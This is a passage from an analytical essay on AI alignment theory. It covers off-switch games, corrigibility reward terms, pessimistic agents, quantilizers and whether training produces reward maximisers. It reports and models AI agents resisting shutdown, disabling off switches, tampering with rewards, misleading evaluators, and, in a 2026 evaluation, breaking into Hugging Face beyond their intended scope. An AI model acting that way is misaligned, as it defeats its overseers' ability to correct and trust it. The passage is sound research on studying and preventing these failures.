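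But a fixed rule can refer to something that changes. "Obey the law in force" needs no rewriting when a parliament passes a new law, and a fixed reward function can take people's current wishes as part of its input. Spizzirri considers a similar proposal, to specify a procedure for working out values instead of the values themselves. He objects that philosophers disagree about the procedure, and that it might give different results in a world transformed by AI. But different results may be right for a changed world. He has shown that designers might pick a bad procedure, but not that a good one must go out of date. He also grants that he has argued only that the known closed remedies fail, and has not ruled out others.

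Rewarding an agent for satisfying people's current wishes creates a different danger, because the agent may find it easier to change those wishes than to satisfy them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for the general problem, in which AI systems influence the preferences by which people later judge them. Spizzirri acknowledges that someone could also manipulate how an open system develops its values, and that checking such a system would be at least as hard as checking a closed one. A closed specification at least gives people a fixed standard to compare the system's behaviour with.

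### Too many values to convey

Even if a correct objective exists and lasts, it may be too large to use. Two sets of theorems support this kind of argument.

1. A correct objective contains a very large number of separate values or safety rules.
2. The cost of conveying them grows with their number, and systems that satisfy them all are too rare to find and too hard to check.
3. Designers have limited time and computing power.
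4. Therefore designers cannot build a system that meets a correct objective.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree. There are M objectives and N participants, who finish when their estimates of each objective are very likely to lie within ε of one another. He proves that for some objectives, any method of communicating takes a number of bits at least proportional to

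M × N² × log(1/ε)

This bound allows approximate agreement, but it depends on a worst case. In the simplest version of his construction, a person and an AI system each hold a random number that the other can't see, and both have to estimate the average of the two on a scale from 0 to 1. For their estimates to be within 0.01 of each other 90% of the time, they must exchange at least log₂(0.9/0.02), or about 5.5 bits. A thousand unrelated objectives of this kind would require about 5,500 bits, the equivalent of a paragraph of text, and a million would require the equivalent of a long novel. The bound becomes prohibitive only if people have an astronomical number of unrelated values, such as one for every possible state of the world. Real values are probably much more connected than that.

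Nayebi also calculates that two agents with limited computing power might need a number of steps with about 26 billion digits to agree on a single objective. But this figure is an upper limit for one method, which makes the agents imitate perfect reasoners, so it doesn't show that other methods would be slow.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the more drastic claim that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that a neural network with randomly chosen parameters has zero probability of being safe. He counts a network as safe if its inputs are at least a distance ε from the nearest point where its behaviour would change from safe to unsafe. In his proof, he claims that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always push this distance below ε.

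This does not follow, because the proof treats the margin as a continuous function of the parameters. If a network has a margin of 0.3 and the required margin is 0.1, every small enough change leaves it above 0.1. Such networks therefore fill a region with nonzero volume, and only those with a margin of exactly 0.1 could fall below it after an arbitrarily small change. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies of a simple kind (0.372%) met his safety threshold, whereas a set of measure zero should have produced none. Rarity among random policies is also weak evidence about what training will find, since training does not search at random and can produce networks that play good chess, which are extremely rare too.

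Another of Yao's theorems assumes that exactly one policy is safe. With 16 possible inputs and a yes-or-no answer to each, that is one policy in 65,536. But if only two of the inputs are dangerous and either answer is safe for the rest, a quarter of all policies are safe.

His result about checking holds up better. Verifying that a policy is safe on every input belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. But the proof requires the checker to notice a single unsafe input among all the possible ones, so for 100-bit inputs it applies only to tolerated failure rates below about 10⁻³⁰. A tester who would accept one failure in 1,000 can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that after about 3,000 random tests without a failure. Yao replies that a capable system with a faulty objective won't act at random, and may seek out the rare cases where the objective fails.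 This is a fair warning against relying on random tests, but it doesn't make every system hard to check, since designers can choose systems that are simple enough to verify.

### A smaller target

The five arguments are strongest against an ambitious definition of alignment, which requires a system to act on the whole of human values. Großmann borrows a list of possible targets from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A modest definition uses a target near the beginning of the list, requiring the system to do what its operator intends and not to cause a catastrophe.

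This requires far less of an objective. People can agree that a cleaning robot should not burn the house down without settling whether population A is better than population D. The operator can say what to do about the vase when it appears, and the target changes if she changes her mind. There are also far fewer values to convey, as Nayebi recommends, and his later work on systems that accept human correction needs only a handful. He adds that a person doesn't have to describe what she wants precisely, as long as she can recognise it.

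Großmann accepts that designers can achieve narrow, well-specified aims under restricted conditions, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions. He also acknowledges that the results he cites on the difficulty of verification concern worst cases. But he thinks "what the operator intends" is still too vague. It could mean her explicit instruction, her broader goal, the result she expected or a result she would have endorsed. After something goes wrong, people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended. He therefore wants people to specify the target beforehand, just as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, he thinks people could reasonably have called it aligned, even if transformers later did great harm.

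This is a good argument for defining terms before an evaluation, but there can still be a fact about what an operator intends. Someone who asks a robot for a coffee clearly does not intend it to knock down her colleagues on the way, even if she has no view on which mug it should use.

Großmann also claims that alignment would not be enough, because systems that each do what their operators intend could still harm society through competition and feedback between them. That seems right, as does the simpler worry that some operators intend harm. These problems limit what the modest aim can achieve, but they don't make it ill-defined.

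The modest aim may also be unsafe to maximise. An agent that minimised the probability of a catastrophe might take control of everything that could contribute to one. An agent that maximised its success at doing what its operator intends might steer her towards intentions that are easy to fulfil. A modest aim gives designers less to specify, but they still have to protect the reward signal, choose its input and worry about small errors.

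### Concepts that models already have

Designers may not have to convey even the modest target from scratch, because language models already have many of the everyday concepts that make them useful as graders. Nayebi suggests that models trained largely on human data may start out with beliefs close to people's on average. Picking one concept out of a million that a model already has takes only 20 bits. This doesn't contradict his lower bound, because the training text already supplied the rest of the information.

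Such a model is a good answer to some of the five arguments. Its training text is full of people's judgements about who is giving in to temptation, which express the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann were looking for. It also contains a great deal about vases and how workers should treat them. The text helps less with population ethics, since people have written in favour of all four conflicting convictions. It also can't settle how people will use a word such as "consent" once AI has created cases that nobody has yet discussed.

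Being close to people's beliefs on average is also a weak guarantee, just as low average error is for a learned reward function. Even a system that understands what people intend may not act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. It had correctly identified what people intended, so a more precise statement of their intentions would probably not have stopped it.

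## Formal objectives proposed as safe

Several researchers have tried to write respect for people's intentions, or caution about unfamiliar behaviour, into the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. They have proved that such rules work under certain assumptions, but a designer would have to make those assumptions true.

### Maximising a reward that the agent does not know

In an assistance game, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only she knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for whatever distinguishes one from another, and chooses the policy with the highest value of

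E[ R_θ(s₁) + γR_θ(s₂) + γ²R_θ(s₃) + … ]

The average is over both the possible values of θ and the possible courses of events. The robot receives no reward signal, so it has to learn about θ from what the person does.

If the robot could learn nothing more about θ, it would act as if it were certain that its reward was the average of all the possible ones. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple case in which it can learn something. Suppose the cleaning robot is deciding whether to clear the papers off its owner's desk. It gives a probability of 0.6 that this is worth 10 to her and 0.4 that it is worth −10. It can clear the desk at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell her its plan and let her switch it off if she objects.

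| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the desk at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is better than acting by 4, the expected loss that her veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even when the robot is 99% confident that the action is good, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8.

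The result depends on the robot treating her decision as evidence of what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would act instead.

### When the robot becomes more certain

A common objection is that the robot stops deferring as it becomes certain. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, and the robot believes with probability p that clearing the desk is good. Acting is then worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is better only if 1 − p is greater than e, that is, if the robot thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the owner is.

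| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with no uncertainty at all about the action's value defers only to a perfectly rational person. They also considered a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

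σ² × (how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with its value) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot)

The robot's uncertainty multiplies the benefit of waiting, so the benefit disappears as the uncertainty does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should sometimes ignore the person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer her an off switch. If the robot's 99% confidence is accurate, its owner is better off when it acts. But even a robot that knows what its owner values may still be uncertain, because she may know things it doesn't, such as that one of the papers is an unfinished tax return. They therefore advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. Extra uncertainty would make the robot defer more, but it would also make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose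 from.

This reply works only if the robot's confidence is justified. A robot with a mistaken model of how people's choices relate to their wishes could be 99% sure and wrong, and it would then bypass the switch exactly when its owner needs it. The robot can't learn that relation from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem for a very capable helper, to which people may look as confused as a toddler looks to an adult. By framing its questions the right way, the helper can make people seem to want almost anything.

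An assistance game has no reward chip to rewire, and the designer does not have to write down the goal. But it assumes that the person has a reward function, so it does not help when values conflict or are unsettled. It also leaves the robot a reason to interfere with people. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it, which a helper might hand out because such people are easy to satisfy. In the off-switch game, the switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

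*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that would each accept shutdown when acting alone can resist it as a group once they take one another's choices into account.

### Five objectives in order of priority

Another approach is to make the agent defer to people whether or not it is uncertain. An agent that accepts correction is called corrigible. In 2015 Nate Soares and others set out five requirements for such an agent: it shuts down when asked, it does not stop people from asking, it does not try to bring about its own shutdown, any agents it builds also accept shutdown, and it otherwise pursues its task. These requirements rule out some simple solutions. For example, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off, which would break the third requirement.

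In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer for utility-maximising agents and proved that it removes their incentive to resist changes to their goals. The proof covers a large set of worlds that contain nothing hostile enough to break the layer.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) first proves that no single reward function makes an agent meet all five requirements in every POMDP with three features. The agent can shut down and earn 0 from then on, it can instead tamper with its reward and receive more than twice the highest normal reward forever, and some states are catastrophic for people but still earn positive reward.

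His alternative has five terms, in order of priority:

1. Deference: 1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. Access to the off switch: minus the amount by which the agent's move changes the probability that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything it tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: minus the average change that its move makes to a set of other quantities, compared with doing nothing.
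5. The task itself, with a utility between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these terms. If w₁ to w₅ are the weights, in decreasing order, and c is the mildest penalty that any side effect can incur under the low-impact term, the weights must satisfy

w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B·w₅

w₃ > w₄/2 + B·w₅

w₄ > 2B·w₅ / c

With B = 1 and c = 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. An agent that acts without waiting loses 20 on deference. It could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, a total of 19. It can gain nothing on access to the switch, because waiting leaves the switch as it was.

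Nayebi proved that in a single round of the off-switch game, every optimal policy for this agent waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, has no penalised side effects and, within those limits, does its task as well as possible. A second theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. Unlike the robot in an assistance game, this agent waits even if it is certain and the person is unreliable, so it would also defer to the toddler. If it is 99% confident and its owner errs 5% of the time, it gives up 0.4 in expected value by deferring.

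The agent maximises one weighted sum, so separating the five terms is not enough to avoid the negative result. Their input matters more. The deference term scores the agent's own choice to wait, and tampering with a later signal can't change whether it waited. A large weight can also give this term the effect of strict priority, because an agent is never uncertain about whether it is waiting. In the earlier fire example, by contrast, a large penalty still let an agent accept a tiny risk.

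### What the guarantee requires

In practice, designers would have to learn some of the terms from data. Nayebi proved that in a single round the probability of a failure is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where C depends on the weights and is 3.2 in the example. To keep the probability below 1% with perfect planning, the model error must be below about 0.0008, on a scale where total utility runs from −29 to 17. The theorem also requires the error to be this small in every possible history, whereas a learned reward usually has a low error only on average. Multiplying all the weights by 100 makes C a hundred times smaller, but it also makes any error in a term count for a hundred times as much.

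Nayebi acknowledges that his design turns the risk of reward hacking into a problem of data coverage and evaluation. This is progress, because people have to get only a few terms right, and they disagree less about whether an off switch works than about which population is best. But some of the terms are harder to write than they look. In the theorem, the agent speaks a finite formal language in which every sentence is either true or false, but an agent speaking English could mislead people without saying anything false. Almost anything a robot does has some side effect. If the smallest penalty for a side effect were 0.001 instead of 0.5, the weight on low impact would have to be more than 2,000 times the weight on the task, and the robot would give up any task to avoid a slight side effect.

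Nayebi proved that an agent can meet the requirements for corrigibility in the single-round game and still do harm on average, since a person might approve bad proposals. With his five terms, the expected benefit is at least zero if the person always switches the agent off when its proposal is worse than shutdown, and if shutdown is not harmful on average. A tired or distracted person would not meet the first condition.

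He also proved that no program can determine in every case whether a hacked agent will ever violate the requirements. An efficient randomised check is possible if it covers only a limited number of steps.

### Pessimism about anything new

A designer can make an agent avoid the unfamiliar instead of listing what it must preserve. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) do this with a version of AIXI in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes worlds with rewards as low as −L, for some large L. The agent maximises expected discounted reward, scaled by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so that a steady reward of 1 has a value of 1. Whenever the highest value it can expect is −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted AI policy.

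Suppose the cleaning robot has earned rewards near 1 for years. One of its hypotheses is that everything will go on as before until it first opens its own casing, after which every reward will be −L. Nothing it has seen counts against this hypothesis, because it has never opened the casing. If L is 10,000 and the robot gives such a disaster a probability of only 0.001, opening the casing is worth at most

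0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10,000) ≈ −9

It already earns close to the maximum, so it has almost nothing to gain by taking the risk.

The safety theorem applies to any event E that a program can recognise from the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, which does not depend on the event, then the agent never brings about E by its own optimising until a mentor has done so. Nobody has to list the dangerous events or know which they are. If opening the casing, covering the dirt sensor and starting a fire all have short enough descriptions, one choice of L rules them all out, as long as no mentor does them.

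One precedent may not be enough to remove the protection. If L is 1,000 times larger than the theorem requires for some event, mentors must have caused that event at least 36 times before the optimising policy can cause it.

The agent also has to be useful, so it sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor and learns from what the mentor does. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, and that the share of time under mentors falls towards zero. But this share falls slowly. With γ at 0.99, their schedule has mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

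A strong guarantee also needs a huge L. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles it, so for a 100-bit event L has to be about 10³⁰, multiplied by an unknown constant. Ebtekar and Cohen limit the expected number of steps on which the agent gives up control for safety to

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true world. If that world takes 1,000 bits to describe and γ is 0.99, the limit is about 7 × 10³⁴ steps. The real number may be far smaller, but no proof yet shows that an agent this cautious would do much by itself within any realistic lifetime.

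Ebtekar and Cohen discuss several other limits. Like AIXI, the agent is not computable. It treats good novelty like bad novelty, so it can't achieve anything with a short description that its mentors never achieve, such as curing a disease. Even a round-numbered time step can count as novel. "Step one million" has a short description, so if L is large enough, a mentor takes over at that step even if nothing else about it is unusual. Mentors must also stay safe when they take over in situations created by the agent's earlier actions. The agent might also build a successor without the same pessimism, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

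Pessimism reduces the need for a correct reward function. The reward can be wrong in situations that the mentors never enter, because the agent stays out of them too. In familiar situations the agent still maximises the reward as given, so errors there are as harmful as they would be without pessimism.

### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015, limit optimisation more directly. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is meant to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash.

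The designer supplies a distribution D over actions that she trusts, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer picks at random from the share q of D that scores highest on the proxy reward. If Q(a) is the probability that it picks action a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under D. With q = 0.01 and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster under D, the chance of disaster is at most one in ten thousand. The chance is that high only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous. If she can accept a risk of one in a thousand, she can lower q to 0.001.

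Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that this guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action. Suppose half the actions in D have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000. These average to 0, so D looks safe. But if all the harmful actions rank above the beneficial ones, the quantilizer picks only harmful ones. Carey proved that when the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only exact imitation of D has a guarantee.

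He also tested quantilizers, trained on recordings of human play, on three simple games with misleading proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of the recordings in the hopping game. In the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in video pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

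### Repeated use and long tasks

The guarantee weakens if an agent quantilizes repeatedly. With a risk of up to one in ten thousand each time, 10,000 separate decisions could bring one disaster on average. The problem is worse when the decisions depend on one another. If an agent picks from the top 1% at each of 100 steps, it may follow a sequence of actions that is up to 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, times as likely as under D. The designer may be able to trust D for single actions without learning anything from it about such a sequence. A reply to the LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* makes the same point, but adds that moderation at each step might still have some benefit that nobody yet understands.

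The agent can avoid this by choosing a complete plan from a trusted distribution over plans. But ordinary plans seldom succeed at long, difficult tasks, so q has to be tiny. *The murderous shortcut* illustrates the danger with an agent that builds a tower of toy bricks next to a human operator. At each step, the agent places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, and with probability 10⁻²⁰ presses a button that both kills the operator and places a normal brick. Otherwise it does nothing. To succeed, it has to place a brick at every step, but the clumsy operator knocks the tower over if he sees a wobbly brick.

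Each step succeeds with a probability of about 1/4 while the operator is alive and about 1/2 after his death, when wobbly bricks are harmless. Killing him early nearly doubles the chance of success for each remaining step. Over 75 steps the advantage grows to about 10²², which outweighs the 10⁻²⁰, so more than 99% of successful plans include the murder. This is consistent with Taylor's bound. Only about one plan in 10⁴² succeeds, so the bound allows the risk to grow by a factor of 10⁴² and no longer limits it.

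A version for MDPs deals with some of these problems. It compares how much of its discounted time a policy π spends in each state, Z_π(s), with the time that a trusted policy σ spends there, and maximises

expected reward − η × (the largest value of Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s) over all states)

where η sets the strength of the penalty. If the trusted policy spends a millionth of its time in disastrous states and the largest ratio is 100, the agent spends at most one part in ten thousand there, however many decisions it makes. A computer can find the best policy in polynomial time if it has the complete model. The agent still can't do much that the trusted policy never does.

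Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their risk. They also warn that lowering q seems to improve performance, so designers may keep lowering it until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build successors that are quantilizers. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely hand its work to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under D. That is a fair answer as long as D comes from people who rarely build powerful maximisers.

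### Aiming for a target

The designers of aspiration-based agents argue that a powerful AI must not maximise any function of the state or history of the world, because no such function can be trusted to capture what matters. In the simplest version, the agent instead acts so that the expected total of some quantity equals a target.

Suppose an agent at home wants 3 apples on average. It can walk to a market and certainly arrive, or take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy 3 apples or 6. Walking can therefore yield any average from 3 to 6, and the bus any average from 2 to 4. If the agent takes the bus, its target of 3 is halfway between 2 and 4. On arrival it sets a new target halfway between 3 and 6, which is 4.5, and meets it by tossing a coin to decide whether to buy 3 or 6. Its overall average is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3.

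The general method works the same way. For each state and action, the agent computes the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach, then adjusts its target so that the target keeps the same relative position in that range. The designers proved that if the agent's model of the world is correct, and is an MDP with finitely many states, none of which can be visited twice, the agent can hit any target between the lowest and highest expected totals available at the start.

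Hitting a target on average is not safe by itself. An agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature is right. But many policies usually hit the same target, whereas a maximiser often has only one best policy. The agent can therefore choose a policy whose results vary little, or one that changes little else in the world. Its safety depends mostly on these further criteria, which the theorem about targets does not supply.

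Critics object that a modest goal can still lead to drastic behaviour. For example, an agent that must make a few trillion paperclips might disable anyone who could interfere. This is a good objection to an agent that tries to be as sure as possible of reaching a threshold. An agent that aims for an exact average gains nothing from greater certainty if it can already hit the target. But it loses its freedom to act differently from a maximiser when the target is the highest average it can achieve. If that average is 6 apples, it has to walk and buy 6, as a maximiser would.

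### Are these written objectives?

If an objective function can score behaviour as well as outcomes, all of these designs can be written as objectives. An assistance game and Nayebi's five terms already have that form. A quantilizer chooses the probabilities Q that give the highest average proxy reward, subject to Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. An aspiration-based agent minimises the distance between an average and a target. No reward function can rank policies by this distance, because the ranking violates the independence axiom. For example, a coin toss between 0 and 6 apples meets a target of 3 on average, but neither result meets it alone.

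None of these proposals is a function of the world's state alone that would be acceptable at its maximum. The assistance game comes closest, but its function is in the person's head, and the designer writes only a rule for learning it. The others score what the agent does, or compare it with what someone trustworthy would do. Instead of a complete description of good outcomes, they rely on something else, such as an owner who vetoes the right proposals, mentors who stay safe, or a distribution of harmless plans. For many tasks, people can probably supply these more easily than a complete description of what they value.

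The theorems describe agents that actually choose by the stated rule. The designers of aspiration-based agents conclude that programmers must write the decision rule by hand rather than let it emerge from training. Developers of language models mostly do the opposite, so a trained network chooses by whatever rule training happens to produce.

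## Whether training on a reward produces a maximiser of it

A network trained on a reward is not guaranteed to learn to maximise it. If networks usually learn some other rule, a designer may not need a function that is safe to maximise. Ngo's second and third arguments from 2020 suggest this. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory, went further in two 2022 essays, arguing that the search for such a function is based on a mistake about what reward does.

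### Where the reward enters an update

Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, adjust a policy's parameters after it has acted. For a single decision, the basic rule is

θ_new = θ + α × R × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, α is the step size, R is the reward that followed, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave the action it took. The last factor is a derivative that measures how much a small increase in θ would raise the logarithm of that probability.

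Suppose the cleaning robot's policy has only two parameters. When the robot looks at a patch of floor, it vacuums with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = θ_dirt × dirt + θ_wood × wood

The input "dirt" is 1 if the patch looks dirty and 0 if it does not, and "wood" is 1 on a wooden floor and 0 on carpet. Both parameters start at 0, so the robot vacuums any patch half the time. One update then goes like this:

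1. The robot sees dirt on a wooden floor and happens to vacuum it.
2. The reward program returns 1.
3. The algorithm computes the derivative for each parameter. For this policy it is (1 − p) times the input, which is 0.5 in both cases.
4. With a step size of 1, the algorithm adds 1 × 1 × 0.5 to each parameter.

Both parameters are now 0.5, and the robot vacuums dirty wood with probability 0.73. If the reward had been 2, the probability would have risen to 0.88. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to 0.27.

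The reward enters the calculation only as a multiplier in the last step. The next time the robot chooses an action, it computes p from the dirt, the wood and the two parameters. Its designer could delete the reward program at this point, and the robot would keep behaving the same way.

The update also changes what the robot does in places it has never been. It now vacuums dirty carpet and clean wood with a probability of 0.62 each, because it can't tell from a single reward whether the dirt or the wood mattered. If the robot later vacuums a clean wooden floor and gets a reward of −1 for wasting its battery, θ_wood drops to about 0.12 and θ_dirt stays at 0.5. But if dirt and wood always occur together in training, the two parameters remain equal, and the robot will vacuum clean wood and dirty carpet with equal probability.

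For a longer task, the algorithm does the same for every action, using the total reward for R. These updates, averaged over everything that could happen under the current policy, point in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The learning algorithm therefore moves towards higher expected reward, but the robot in the example has no representation of reward. Ngo has suggested asking separately what the learning algorithm optimises and what the policy optimises.

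### What the convergence theorems assume

Under certain conditions, a learning method provably ends up with the policy with the highest expected reward. Value iteration is a simple example. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each state. On every sweep, for each action available in a state, it adds the next reward to γ times the value of the state that follows. The highest of these sums becomes the state's new value.

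The value of a large reward therefore spreads backwards through the table, one step per sweep. With γ at 0.99, a single reward of 1,000 a hundred steps away is worth about 366 now, while cleaning at 0.5 per step is worth 50. After about a hundred sweeps, the robot's best action is to set off for the distant reward, whatever it is. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner remarks that an algorithm with such a guarantee could force you to become a drug addict, even if the drugs were on the other side of the world.

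Value iteration needs a complete model of the world. Q-learning and similar methods learn from experience, but their proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Ngo's second argument is that real agents receive rewards in only a tiny fraction of the possible states and have to generalise to the rest. For example, if a house contains 50 objects that can each be in ten places, there are 10⁵⁰ arrangements, and a robot that trains for a billion steps sees at most one in 10⁴¹ of them.

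The rewards that a function assigns to states the robot never visits in training have no effect on training. Two functions that agree on every step the robot takes in training produce the same robot, even if one gives its highest reward for something harmless and the other for burning the house down. So proving that a reward function is safe to maximise does not show that a robot trained on it will be safe.

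Turner adds that an agent that tried every action even once would quickly kill itself, so no sensible design explores that way. He concludes that the theorems do not apply to real agents "even in spirit". He is right that the guarantee no longer holds, but a system could still come to pursue reward by generalising from the few states it has seen. The fact that the theorems do not apply does not show how likely this is.

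### Rewards designed to teach

Ngo's third argument concerns parts of a reward function that aren't meant to describe the goal. Engineers often add an exploration bonus, for instance 1/√n for the nth visit to a state. A robot's first visit to a cupboard then earns an extra 1, and its hundredth earns 0.1. While most of the house is still new, the robot may score highest by visiting cupboards and leaving the floor dirty. Unlike the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the bonus can change which policy is best. Engineers use it anyway because a robot that has looked everywhere learns sooner where the dirt is.

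An engineer can judge a reward by whether it is good to train on. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the finished statue. He thinks people who treat reward purely as a statement of what they want lose sight of how learning works and rule out useful strategies.

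A designer still has to consider what behaviour such a reward favours, because a system trained for long enough on a badly chosen bonus may learn to collect it.

### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot that was a reward optimizer would rather sit in a dirty house while its chip sends a reward of 1 than clean the house with the chip disconnected. Turner argues that training will probably not make reward an agent's main motive.

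In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network while the network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the robot's arm, so the update strengthens computations such as "if rubbish is in the centre of view, grab it". Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Pressing it would only make the robot more likely to press it again, and nothing in its training has made it want that. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something pleasant that any agent would want.

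Turner sees no reason for early training to favour thoughts about reward, such as "if putting rubbish away leads to reward, do it", over other thoughts that accompany the rewarded action. If the robot works in a blue room, he argues, those would include thoughts about keeping the walls blue.

He also answers the argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects agents for getting reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their aim. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects equally strongly for getting reward and for reaching red objects.

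Turner also argues that a capable agent would protect the goal it already has, like the chess agent that keeps its utility function because it would win fewer games without it. A robot that cares about tidiness would therefore not press the button, and he thinks people avoid addictive drugs for the same reason. But he quotes Quintin Pope as saying that such an AI would probably still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its values.

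Turner concedes that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expects AI systems to have weaker, secondary motives of this kind. He accepts that AIXI maximises reward by definition, but doubts that any real trained system approaches it. He also says that an agent that presses the button by accident early in training could get hooked on it, so its designers should keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. He had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. Even so, his conclusions in 2022 included the broad advice to "Stop worrying about finding 'outer objectives' which are safe to maximize."

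### Caring about diamonds or about evaluations of diamonds

In the second essay, Turner considers what would happen if designers succeeded in making an agent care only about its objective. Suppose they want diamonds, and the objective is the number of diamonds that a very intelligent person expects a plan to produce. The agent then cares about that person's estimate. If an honest plan would get an estimate of a thousand diamonds, and a misleading plan would get an estimate of a million but produce none, the agent prefers the misleading plan. Turner compares this to building a superintelligent sociopath who cares only about making toasters, then trying to arrange the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds.

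He is 95% confident that any such objective has inputs that score highly for reasons unrelated to what its designers meant to measure. There are enormously many possible plans, the agent searching through them is very capable, and real tasks have no precise definition. The designers would need an evaluation that withstands a system trying to fool it. He would rather train the agent to care about diamonds in the first place.

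An agent that cares about diamonds also has to estimate how many each plan will produce, and if it searches hard enough it will find plans that it overestimates. Unlike an agent that cares about the estimate, it has a reason to look for its own errors, because a plan that only seems to produce diamonds does not give it what it wants.

Turner also says that nobody knows an objective for any real-world task that would be safe for a powerful planner to maximise. Researchers have failed to specify one for human values, for making diamonds, and even for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Since they have failed with simple goals as well as complicated ones, he suspects that the difficulty comes from requiring a robust evaluation. That is plausible, and it fits the proposals that rely on vetoes, mentors or trusted distributions rather than on scoring outcomes alone. But the failures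 don't show that his alternative is easier. No one has a reliable method for making an AI system care about diamonds either, and developers who try to train one will usually have to reward it for what looks to an evaluator like making diamonds.

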